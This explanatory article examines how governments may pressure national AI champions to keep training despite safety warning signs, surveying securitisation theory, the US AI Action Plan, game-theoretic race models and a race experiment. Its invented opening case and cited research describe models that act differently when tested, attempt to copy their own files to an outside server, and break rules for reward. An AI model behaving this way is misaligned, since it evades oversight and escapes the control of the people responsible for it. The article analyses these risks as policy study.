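# Government pressure on national AI champions to keep pace with foreign rivals

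## What does it mean for a government to push an AI developer onward?

A *national champion* is a firm, usually private, that a government favours and expects to serve the national interest against foreign competitors. The British government backed the merger of four chemical firms into Imperial Chemical Industries in 1926, and France built much of its post-war industrial policy on supporting such firms. In artificial intelligence (AI), the candidates are the *frontier developers*, the companies that build the most capable general AI models.

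A developer's status as a national champion becomes a problem when the developer wants to stop. Suppose a company in California is halfway through training its next model. Its testers find that the model can detect when it is being tested and behaves well when it does. In one test, which it misidentified as real use, it tried to copy its own files to an outside server. Nobody knows why, and the chief executive wants to pause training for two months to find out. Officials in Washington believe a Chinese laboratory is three months behind and does not intend to stop, so they ask her to reconsider.

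The case is invented, but parts of it resemble real events. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites evidence that frontier systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour in response, and that some knowingly break rules to get a reward. Developers also paused work in 2026.

The testers found a *warning sign*, which is evidence from tests or incidents that a model may be dangerous or may escape its developer's control. They most fear *loss of control*, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and the developers cannot stop or correct it. The chief executive's decision is a *halt*, which can mean that the developer stops training a model, stops using it inside the company, or withholds its release. A *pause* is a halt meant to be temporary.

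Withholding a release costs a company revenue and does little about a model that might escape from inside the company. Its engineers can still use the model to write code and build its successor. Officials who worry about falling behind in capability may therefore object strongly to a stop in training but tolerate a delayed release, especially if their own agencies can use the model in the meantime.

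*State pressure* is anything a government does that makes it harder for a developer to halt. The term is deliberately broad and covers both a legal order and an official's refusal to help two competitors stop at the same time.

### How competition becomes a security matter

A government needs a reason to set aside the normal rules and override a company's judgement about the safety of its own product. *National-security framing* provides one by presenting AI as a matter of the state's survival or power, which justifies exceptional measures. Ordinary industrial policy does not provide such a reason, since officials who favour a carmaker do not usually ask it to keep selling cars with faulty brakes.

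Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described the general process, which they called securitisation, in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Scholars know their approach as the Copenhagen School. A person with some authority, the "securitising actor", declares that something of value, the "referent object", faces an existential threat. If the audience accepts the declaration, the actor gains support for what the book calls "emergency measures beyond rules that would otherwise bind" (quoted in E-International Relations' *Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border*).

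The declaration is what philosophers of language call a speech act, something done by speaking, like making a promise or naming a ship. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* explains that, on this theory, calling something a threat to security is also a speech act. If the audience rejects the claim, the article notes, the attempt fails and remains only a "securitising move".

In the California case, the securitising actor is the president or one of his advisers, and the referent object is American power. The audience is Congress, the courts, the voters and, in a way, the company, because its engineers have to do the work. The declaration would permit some departure from the normal rule that a private firm decides what to build.

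Securitisation theory has limits that bear on AI. Stritzel (2007) judged that scholars had only begun to develop the idea into a comprehensive theory of security, and the Copenhagen School does not explain why actors securitise. Calling a race securitised also does not show whether the threat is real, since a securitised race can be as dangerous as officials claim.

An official or a developer may also declare that the model itself is the existential threat and ask for exceptional powers to stop it. Security language can therefore support slowing down as well as speeding up, depending on who persuades the audience about where the danger lies.

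Members of the school worried about what happens after persuasion succeeds. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) summarises their fear that responses would escalate outside legal and political limits, and gives the security dilemma as the classic example. One state acts to make itself safer. Other states cannot tell whether this is defensive, so they take their own precautions, and everyone ends up less secure.

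### From AI nationalism to the AI Action Plan

In his June 2018 essay *AI Nationalism*, the British technology investor Ian Hogarth expected machine learning to unsettle the international order by affecting jobs and wealth, enabling new weapons, and speeding up science in general, which he thought might be the most profound of the three changes. He predicted that governments would respond by supporting national champions, blocking foreign takeovers and competing for talent. At the time, he wrote, only the United States and China had top-tier champions, seven companies in all.

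Hogarth listed nine things a state might do, roughly from the most common to the rarest. The list begins with research funding and favourable standards, then moves on to subsidies for venture capital, direct investment and government purchases. Next come bans on foreign acquisitions, investments and partnerships, and last is nationalisation. He expected states to use the rarer measures more often. His leading example was DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014 for £400 million. He asked whether the British government should have blocked the sale or might even reverse it.

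All nine measures strengthen a champion or keep it in national hands. None is designed for a champion that wants to stop, though nationalisation would let the government decide whether it does. Hogarth did see a connection with safety, because he thought the resulting arms race could bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people, sooner. He called nationalism "a dangerous path" and hoped that AI would eventually become a global public good.

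The argument from foreign competition is powerful, but it does not always determine policy. One of his forecasts was that Washington would leave Google and Amazon alone on antitrust because it would care more about strengthening its position against China. The Justice Department nevertheless sued Google in 2020, and the Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in 2023.

By late 2018, talk of an AI "arms race" was common enough that a scholarly blog post from Cambridge University Press, *Are the United States and China locking themselves into an Artificial Intelligence 'arms race'?* (2018), argued for seeing it as more than commercial competition, because general-purpose technologies have long-term consequences for both wealth and security. Six years after Hogarth's essay, the idea had spread well beyond the two leading countries. The essays in the AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024)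 survey industrial policies from governments with quite different motives, and the editors found that these policies had largely reinforced the belief that AI deserves state strategies and spending.

The fullest American statement is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025). In its epigraph, President Donald Trump calls it a "national security imperative" to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In the introduction, the science adviser Michael Kratsios, the AI adviser David Sacks, and the national security adviser Marco Rubio wrote that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI and had to win it as it had won the space race.

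The *race narrative* is the claim that the United States and China are competing for AI supremacy and that one of them will win. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's version from September 2026: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They answer that at most one country could win such a race and that nothing guarantees it would be the United States.

As a securitising move, the plan found a receptive audience. The Hill reported that month that outside observers generally thought the administration was not overstating the intensity of the race or the importance of winning it. The measures, however, were mostly ordinary. The plan called on agencies to repeal rules that hinder AI development, speed up permits for data centres and review earlier Federal Trade Commission investigations. Axios' *White House releases AI action plan* (2025) described it as a green light for industry to move as rapidly as it wants,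 which allows companies to speed up but does not require them to.

Other passages leave room for caution. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio wanted the government to monitor "emerging and unforeseen risks". The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), reproduced in full in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, acknowledges that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood" and proposes a defence research programme on controlling them. It also leaves whether and how to release open models, which anyone may download and modify, "fundamentally up to the developer".

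The plan also had little legal force of its own. *Trump's Plan for AI*, a paper from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, pointed out that the plan's key provisions were only proposals and relied on tools available to the federal government. Trump signed three executive orders to put parts of the plan into effect. According to the White House, they concerned AI exports, permits for data centres and "woke AI" in federal agencies. The plan matters indirectly for a halt, because it publicly committed the administration to a goal that a halt would appear to threaten.

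### Five forms of pressure

A government can order a developer to carry on, though how far American law allows such compulsion depends on particular statutes. The Action Plan contains one related proposal, under which the Defense Department was to seek agreements with cloud providers and other operators for "priority access to computing resources" in a national emergency, according to the text in AGORA. Such agreements would secure computing resources for the military but would not force reluctant engineers to finish training a model.

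Punishment leaves the decision with the company but penalizes it for halting, for example with a lost contract or an investigation. The White House took this approach with American states in its AI plan, where it told agencies with AI money to limit funding if a state's AI rules might make that funding less effective. It also proposed that the government buy large language models only from developers whose systems are free of "top-down ideological bias". Neither condition concerns halting, but an administration that already attaches conditions to its money could add one that does.

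It is hard to say when rewards count as pressure. A research grant that a company keeps even if it halts development is simply support. A contract that pays on delivery of a stronger model by March does create pressure, because the company loses the money if it stops. Rewards also make developers more dependent on the government over time. A developer that has planned its data centres around federal land and quick permits has more to fear from an unfriendly official than one that never asked for either.

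Exhortation is the easiest form of pressure for a government to apply. A president can say publicly that a company is letting the country down, or an adviser can say so in a private call. The effect depends on who else hears it, since employees, investors and customers may also act on the message. Exhortation is also the hardest form for outsiders to measure, because a private call may leave no record and a chief executive who gives in has good reason to describe the decision as her own.

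A government can also push developers onward by refusing to help competitors stop together. Two developers may each prefer that both stop, but each will stop only if it expects the other to. Game theorists call this an assurance game or stag hunt. A government can help build the missing trust by bringing the companies together, assuring them that it will not treat an agreement as an illegal cartel, or negotiating with the rival state whose developers they fear. If it declines, a company that halts must bear the whole burden alone. Although the government has ordered nothing and punished nobody, its refusal counts as pressure because it can affect the company's decision as much as a fine would.

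### What must happen for pressure to defeat a halt

Pressure defeats a halt only if a series of things all happen:

1. Someone recognises the warning sign for what it is.
2. The firm decides to stop.
3. The government objects.
4. The government has means of pressure and uses them.
5. The firm yields, or another domestic firm carries on in its place.

If any link fails, government pressure is not what prevented a halt, although the result may be no safer. The first link can easily fail, because a model that behaves well in tests may give its developers no cause for concern. Rendall and colleagues warn that apparent success in making AI do as its designers wish could leave companies and governments complacent. Training would then continue without any pressure from officials.

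All five links must hold, so their probabilities multiply. If each had an 80 per cent chance of holding given the ones before it, the whole chain would hold about one time in three. At 50 per cent each, it would hold about 3 per cent of the time. These numbers are only illustrations, but the same reasoning makes a vivid story about one link, such as a furious president, weaker evidence about the final outcome than it seems.

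The links also affect one another. A frightening warning sign makes the first two more likely to hold but may make the third less likely, since evidence that alarms a chief executive may alarm a national security adviser too. If the evidence is weak, officials can dismiss it, but the company may never try to stop. The dangerous case lies in between, when the evidence convinces the engineers but not the officials. Rendall and colleagues give a reason to expect such cases. They argue that policymakers who lack concrete experience of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, are likely to dismiss it as science fiction.

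Pressure can also keep a halt from ever being proposed, because a chief executive who expects a hostile reaction may not suggest one. From outside, this looks like a failure of the second link, and nobody will count it as government interference.

A government can push AI development onward by pressing a reluctant company or by backing its competitor. Companies do refuse their governments. Hogarth recalls that Google decided in 2018 not to renew a Pentagon contract after more than 4,000 employees protested. But in a country with several frontier developers, one firm's refusal may change little if officials can offer a competitor money, chips and encouragement. If the competitor would have carried on regardless, the halt failed because of commercial rivalry, and it would be wrong to blame the state.

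### Why the speed of progress matters

How much this pressure matters depends on how fast AI is improving. Some researchers expect an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same work faster. Rendall and colleagues report a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts in which more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. They also quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century's worth of progress in a decade is likely if developers keep scaling AI without a collective agreement to slow down.

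If progress were ten times faster, the California company's two-month halt would forgo as much progress as a twenty-month halt at the old pace. The halt would still cut its lead over the rival from three months to one, but each of those months would represent ten months of progress at the old pace. Officials who fear a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals, would see the halt as far more dangerous than in ordinary times.

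The case for stopping grows at the same rate. If the company trains through those two months, its model may gain twenty months' worth of ability while investigators have had only eight or nine weeks to find out why it tried to copy itself. AI tools might speed up the investigation too, but the investigators would then be relying on the kind of system they distrust. Rendall and colleagues argue that people could not control a superintelligence determined to thwart them, so the only chance to stop it would come before it reached that level. Experts disagree about whether anyone would detect the problem in time. Even if someone did, a few weeks of government resistance could use up the time when a halt would still work.

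Progress may be much slower. Sceptics note that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything. A lead may also be short-lived, because rivals can steal secrets or catch up cheaply through *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If progress is slower, a two-month delay would set a company back by roughly two months, and the company and the government would have time to argue, change their minds and try again.

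## Why might a government want to continue after a warning sign?

An official who urges the California company to continue may believe everything its testers report. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example. Suppose the US government sees a 10 per cent chance that it will lose control of its own superintelligence, with human survival at stake. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not, and it expects that to end in either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. If it considers those two outcomes equally bad, it will continue because stopping carries the greater risk.

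The 20 per cent figure is the doubtful one, because it depends on what Beijing would do after an American halt, which depends in turn on what Beijing expects from Washington. Several groups have used game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on one another, to work out when rivals in AI would stop.

### How rivalry erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced a model that later work on AI races still starts from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and an upper limit µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

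A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between the teams. The team does not care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

If one team reduces its safety slightly, it becomes more likely to beat a close rival, which is worth more to it when enmity is high. But in the races it would have won anyway, it now wins with a more dangerous system. The teams settle where this gain and loss balance, at a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, the equilibrium safety level is µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams. Safety therefore falls with more rivals or more enmity, and rises with µ because reducing safety seldom changes the winner when abilities differ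 widely.

Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities raises the risk of disaster. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 2, the formulas give a risk of zero if nobody knows anyone's capability, 33 per cent if each team knows only its own, and 42 per cent if both know everything. Halving the enmity lowers the last two figures to 19 and 23 per cent. Going from two teams to five raises the risk when nobody knows anyone's capability from zero to 60 per cent.

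If everyone can see how far ahead the leader is, the runner-up can overtake only by giving up more safety than the size of that lead. The leader therefore cuts its own precautions just enough that overtaking is not worth the risk. At full enmity, a leader that is ahead by 0.1 ends up with a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90 per cent chance of disaster. A leader that cannot see how close its rival is cannot make this calculation.

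The exception is when enmity is low and skimping on safety brings large gains. Two teams that know each other's capabilities as well as their own can then be safer than two that know only their own, though two teams that know neither are still the safest.

An intelligence agency that tells the president a Chinese laboratory is three months behind provides the kind of knowledge that raises the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The result does not apply to knowledge about the danger itself, because they assume that every team already knows how risk depends on precautions. Their model therefore provides no reason to avoid investigating a warning sign or telling a rival about it.

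### Four outcomes for two states

In that model a disaster is never worse than defeat by a hated rival. Human extinction plainly could be, and Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow for this. They model two states, each of which either races or pauses, and use four quantities:

- The capability gap is the leader's advantage in such things as computing power, research and wealth.
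- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A state that loses safely gets 1 − W, so at W = 1 the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, has a safe win as its unit and no upper limit.
- Uncertainty, σ, sets how much luck there is in the race. When σ is low, the stronger side nearly always wins.

Roussel and colleagues assume that a state creates no risk by pausing, but that if it races and wins, it causes a catastrophe for both sides 15 per cent of the time. They base the 15 per cent on expert surveys. In the 2023 survey already mentioned, between 38 and 51 per cent of the experts saw at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes such as a permanent loss of human control. These surveys concern advanced AI in general, so they cannot show how much of the danger comes from racing.

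The model has four possible outcomes. In Safe Harmony, both states pause because neither thinks a better chance of winning is worth the risk of catastrophe. In Preemption, both race even if they expect catastrophe, because each fears the other's victory more. Trust is an assurance game, or *trust game*, in which each state will pause only if it expects the other to, so both pausing and both racing are stable. Subversion requires one state to be clearly ahead. The leader pauses, while the laggard keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it.

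With evenly matched states, W = 1 and low uncertainty (σ = 0.1), the formulas in the paper's appendix give Preemption when C is below 1.6, Trust when C is between 1.6 and 8.9, and Safe Harmony when C is above 8.9. Doubling the uncertainty to σ = 0.2 narrows the Trust range to between 0.8 and 2.2, so both states pause at a much lower C.

Suppose one state has a lead and would win 88 per cent of the time if both raced or both paused. The laggard can raise its chance from 12 to 38 per cent by racing alone, and does so while C is below 3.6. The leader pauses, whatever the laggard does, once C passes 1.4. Between those values the outcome is Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. Above 3.6 both pause. On this model, a government that is sure of a comfortable lead has less reason to resist a halt than one in a close race. Yet Donald Trump, as quoted by Rendall and colleagues,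 says America is already "leading China, and all others" and treats the lead as a reason to press on.

The paper's inputs deserve more suspicion than its algebra, which anyone can check. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The paper acknowledges that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited.

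### An invented example

A simpler case, with made-up numbers, shows where the thresholds come from. Two evenly matched states have each seen a warning sign and must decide whether to continue. Each values winning without a catastrophe at 1, losing without one at 0, and a catastrophe at −C. The chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent if both continue, 10 per cent if only one does and zero if neither does. Each state has a 50 per cent chance of winning if both make the same choice, and a state that continues alone has a 90 per cent chance.

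If both states halt, each gets an expected payoff of 0.5. If only one continues, it has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe and, if it does, a 90 per cent chance of winning. Its payoff is therefore 0.81, minus 0.1C for the risk, where C is the loss from a catastrophe. The state that halted gets only 0.09, also minus 0.1C, because a catastrophe would harm both states. If both continue, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 85 per cent, so each gets half of 0.85, minus 0.15C.

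| Payoff to one state | Rival halts | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| It halts | 0.5 | 0.09 − 0.1C |
| It continues | 0.81 − 0.1C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

If the rival halts, continuing is the better choice when 0.81 − 0.1C is more than 0.5, which holds when C is below 3.1. If the rival continues, continuing is the better choice when 0.425 − 0.15C is more than 0.09 − 0.1C, which holds when C is below 6.7.

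If C is below 3.1, continuing is best whatever the rival does. At C = 1, for example, both states continue and get 0.275 each, although they would have got 0.5 each if both had halted. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. If C is above 6.7, halting is best whatever the rival does. Between 3.1 and 6.7, the states are in a trust game, and the best choice depends on how likely the rival is to halt. At C = 3.5, a state should halt only if it is at least 80 per cent confident that the rival will too. That threshold falls to 31 per cent at C = 5 and 11 per cent at C = 6.

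C determines how much risk of catastrophe a government would accept to avoid losing the race. Suppose a government is certain to lose unless it takes a gamble that brings either victory or catastrophe. With a C of 3.1, it would accept up to a 24 per cent chance of catastrophe. With a C of 6.7, it would accept up to 13 per cent. Actual officials' tolerance for risk could well fall in or above that range. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who published a strategy for superintelligence in 2025, that officials might tolerate a "double-digit risk" of losing control if the alternative was to lag behind a rival. Rendall's team compares this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

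### Would the winner really dominate?

Those who favour racing usually assume that the first country to reach superintelligence will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compares its military effect to that of nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman accept the assumption of a decisive advantage for the sake of argument, and also assume that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that if these assumptions hold, a race undermines the security it is supposed to bring.

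They argue first that if superintelligence could disable a nuclear deterrent, China would have reason to attack American data centres before the project was finished, perhaps with conventional weapons or cyberattacks. Secrecy would not solve the problem, because the American lead disappears if Chinese spies can steal the research, and an attack becomes more tempting if they cannot. China might hold back if it thought it could win the race itself, but only in a very close race, which would leave the United States no time to spare for safety.

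Second, a lead over a nuclear power can be decisive only if AI improves very suddenly, since rivals could copy or disrupt a slower advance. A sudden jump would also leave the least time to develop methods of control, and a system that can defeat any army would be especially dangerous to lose control of. The claim that the winner takes all is therefore also a reason to think that C is large, and a strong argument against setting W at its maximum while treating the warning sign as a minor matter.

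Katzke and Futerman add that even a superintelligence that obeyed its owners would threaten democracy, because the few people controlling it could overpower their own country as easily as a foreign one.

They conclude that the contest is a trust dilemma, their name for a trust game, and illustrate it with payoffs of 10 to each side for mutual restraint and 1 each for a race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one that held back gets 0. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11 per cent chance that the other will. But the payoffs are only an illustration, and the conclusion follows from setting the value of lone victory at a fifth of that of mutual restraint. A president who trusts his engineers to control the system, and himself with the power it brings, may well prefer lone victory, which would make the contest a prisoner's dilemma again for him.

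Analysts also disagree about whether the advantage would be decisive. Rendall and colleagues report that some fear advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers or create an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, are among those who argue that espionage could make any lead short-lived. Katzke and Futerman themselves note that if the benefits of AI spread gradually through economies, as those of industrialisation did, other states could probably keep up militarily.

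No experiment can settle whether a lead in AI would be decisive, and the sceptics describe more specific mechanisms. But a false belief in a decisive lead can do much of the same damage as a real one. Rendall and colleagues point out that even unjustified worries about a first strike might make states quick to attack in a crisis.

### Seeing the other side stop

In a trust game, much depends on what each side can observe. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study this in *Racing to Ruin* with a model of two firms, which they say may also fit the United States and China. Each firm steadily improves its technology until it stops for good. Its profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The risk of a disaster that ends all profits depends only on how advanced the leading firm's technology is, and disappears once both firms have stopped.

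A firm has reason to continue as long as a little more technology would raise its profits by a larger proportion than the added chance of losing them. Rivalry increases that gain. In one of the paper's examples, two firms sharing a prize stop when the rate of disaster reaches 0.3 per unit of time if their shares are fixed, but may continue until it reaches 0.8 if the shares depend on who is ahead.

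If each firm can immediately see whether the other has stopped, neither goes past that upper limit, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see it and stop too. This may not hold when detection is slow. The first firm to stop falls behind while its rival continues unaware, and it still faces the risk that the rival creates. If detection is slow enough, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

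Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that the other is a "crazy type" that will never stop. They consider a setting so dangerous that rational firms would rather stop at once. With low trust, every equilibrium still ends in disaster. With moderate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both possible, and with high trust two rational firms are very unlikely to race for ever. Faster detection does not always help, because at moderate trust it can lead each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped, which eliminates the equilibrium in which both stop at once.

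This fits what two chief executives, quoted by Fudenberg and Koh, said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that too, but thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about verification because a project to build superintelligence would need huge data centres that are difficult to hide. They also argue that verification need not be perfect when mutual restraint is so much better than a race. They may be right about a long ban on building superintelligence, but a two-month pause is harder to check. Satellites can show that a data centre exists, but not whether its chips are training a new model. If a government doesn't help with checking, its companies remain in the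 slow-detection case.

Armstrong and colleagues find that knowing how capable a rival is can encourage risk. Knowing that the rival has stopped is a different kind of information, and it can make stopping safe. A government could in principle show that development has stopped while keeping its capabilities secret, though inspectors who examine a data centre may learn about both.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also model how uncertainty, information and competition can lead states to deploy risky technology or spend too little on safety, according to *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), which tests race behaviour on human subjects. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* again compares unknown, private and public capabilities, and also considers how much difference a small lead makes. It appears to be an early version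 of a 2024 article by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager. Roussel and colleagues cite that article to support two of their own results, that near-equality is the most dangerous position and that a smaller prize for winning leaves more room for a pause.

### What the answer depends on

Changing one assumption at a time in the invented example shows how sensitive its thresholds are.

| Change | Continuing is always best if C is below | Halting is always best if C is above |
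|---|---|---|
| No change | 3.1 | 6.7 |
| The loser keeps half the value of winning | 1.05 | 2.85 |
| Officials believe only a third of the stated risk | 11.1 | 22.7 |
| A mutual halt still leaves a 5 per cent risk | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Losing is worth −1 instead of 0 | 7.2 | 14.4 |

If Fearon and the other sceptics are right, the loser keeps a lot, and a fairly modest fear of catastrophe is enough to justify a halt. A disagreement about the risk matters even more, and it can divide a company and its government even when neither is reckless or indifferent to catastrophe. Suppose both put C at 8. The company accepts the stated risks and wants to halt whatever the rival does. Officials who think the risks are only a third as large want to continue whatever the rival does.

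Roussel and colleagues avoid such disputes by giving both states the same known risk. They also assume that whatever makes racing more dangerous makes it faster by the same amount. If the risk doubles from 15 to 30 per cent, the value of C above which a state would pause alone rises from 8.9 to about 21, because the rival now gains so much speed by racing. This assumption makes sense if the danger comes from skipping safety tests, but it makes little sense for a warning sign, since discovering that a model tried to copy itself does not make it quicker to build.

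Perhaps the weakest assumption is that if both states pause, one of them eventually builds a safe superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues make this assumption, and the invented example uses it too. Suppose instead that a 5 per cent risk remains after both have paused. The two thresholds then meet at 6.7, and there is no longer a trust game. Any government with a C below that figure will continue even if it fully trusts its rival. Officials could reasonably ask the California company what it expects to learn in two months, and their case for continuing is much stronger if it has no good answer.

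These models leave out temporary pauses. In Roussel and colleagues' model each state chooses once, and in Fudenberg and Koh's a firm that stops can never restart. A real company can pause for two weeks, see if its rivals follow, and resume if they do not. It therefore loses less by taking the first step towards a mutual halt than the payoff for halting alone suggests.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is currently trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. If they are right, China has in effect already halted, and in the original example any American government with a C above 3.1 would do best to halt as well.

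### When losing costs the government more than the firm

The models treat a state as one rational actor. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification and give the American presidency as an example. The party in power also competes against the other party, with an election every four years, and what helps it win may be bad for the country in the long run.

Political blame can change the decision even when everyone agrees about the danger. The last row of the table describes a government for which losing the race is a punishment, worth −1. Suppose C is 7 for both the government and the company, and they agree about the risk, the odds of winning and how bad a catastrophe would be. The company, for which losing is worth 0, will halt whatever the rival does. The government will continue whatever the rival does, because halting risks a defeat that it expects voters to blame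 it for. A president who halts and falls behind has to defend a visible loss and can seldom prove that the halt prevented anything.

A government might also want to stop after a frightening incident when the company wants to continue. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster costs the firms only their future profits. A company that reasoned this way would ignore the harm to everyone else, whereas a government has to answer to the people who would suffer.

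Roussel and colleagues believe that governments are coming to see losing control of AI as more harmful than they once did. They cite the expert warnings of 2023, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that November, and the AI safety institutes that followed. They also cite a Future of Life Institute poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Most of the official actions they cite predate the AI Action Plan. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven that presents the same model to general readers, calls it "a separate question" whether the conditions for a moratorium currently hold. The poll is better evidence about voters than about officials. It would change a president's calculation only if he expected those voters to punish him at least as severely for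 a reckless system as for a lost race.

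## Do competitors take more risk when they fall behind?

In some game-theory models of calculating rivals, the trailing side has the most to gain by continuing to race. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people behave in such a contest in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Their data do not fully support the claim in the title.

### A race for two pounds

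Each participant played a company racing one other company for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so races should last nine rounds on average. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

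Unsafe development also earned 1.4 points more per round, whatever the opponent did. But at the end, a player who had won or tied could suffer a "setback" and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

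For a race of nine rounds, these rules give the following average earnings in points.

| How the two play | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| One chooses Unsafe once, the other never (earnings of the first) | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| One always chooses Unsafe, the other never (earnings of the first) | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Both always choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

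Against an opponent who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe choice is enough to win, and it scores well even at the highest risk. Choosing Unsafe every time against that opponent is a bad idea unless the maximum risk is 10 per cent. Against an opponent who always chooses Unsafe, choosing Unsafe every time also makes sense at 60 per cent, because it averages 27 points, whereas choosing Safe once loses the race and leaves 16.6.

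Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses in advance, which prevents researchers from fitting a hypothesis to the results. They expected players facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent to choose Safe more often than players facing a maximum of 60 per cent. They also expected a player's general appetite for risk to predict Unsafe choices. To measure that appetite, they had everyone pick one of six gambles beforehand, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin toss between 2 and 70.

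The results supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, players in both groups chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time, and their choice of gamble did not predict how they raced.

After seeing these results, Fernández Domingos and Han added the group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, which chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison but not in the regressions, which control for age, sex, nationality and the pairing of players. South Africans made up 69 per cent of the new group, against 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group and 43 per cent of the 90 per cent group, and the researchers recruited the groups at different times. The risk level may therefore not explain the gap.

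### How firm is the finding on falling behind?

After rejecting their hypotheses, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. They label this work exploratory. Such findings need more caution than preregistered ones, because anyone who examines enough patterns will find some that arose by chance.

They estimated how a player's chance of choosing Unsafe varied with the opponent's last choice and the player's lead in steps. A positive coefficient means that Unsafe became more likely. The p-value is the probability of finding an association at least that strong if none existed, and researchers conventionally want it below 0.05.

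| Version of the analysis | Opponent's last choice was Unsafe | Each step of lead |
|---|---|---|
| Separate effects | 0.863 (p < 0.001) | 0.106 (p < 0.1) |
| Separate effects and the player's first choice | 0.832 (p < 0.001) | 0.065 (not significant) |
| Interactions | 0.640 (p = 0.001) | −0.238 (p = 0.113) |
| Interactions and the player's first choice | 0.607 (p = 0.002) | −0.296 (p = 0.048) |
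| Preregistered type of model | 0.282 (p = 0.057) | −0.286 (p = 0.064) |

The result for the opponent's last choice is fairly robust. The coefficient stays positive in every version, although it narrowly misses the conventional threshold for statistical significance in the preregistered type of model. A coefficient of 0.607 would turn an even chance of choosing Unsafe into a 65 per cent chance.

The result for race position is fragile. It passes the threshold in only one of five versions, and only just. In the two simplest versions, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often than players who were behind.

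In the versions with interactions, the effect of a lead can depend on what both players did in the previous round, and the −0.296 applies only when both had chosen Safe. In the other cases, the coefficients add up to about −0.08 if only the opponent had chosen Unsafe, +0.17 if only the player had, and +0.21 if both had. So a player who had just chosen Unsafe was, if anything, more likely to choose it again when ahead.

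Players who are ahead usually got there by choosing Unsafe, so comparing leaders with laggards partly means comparing bold people with cautious ones. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their coefficients are associations and do not isolate the effect of one round on the next.

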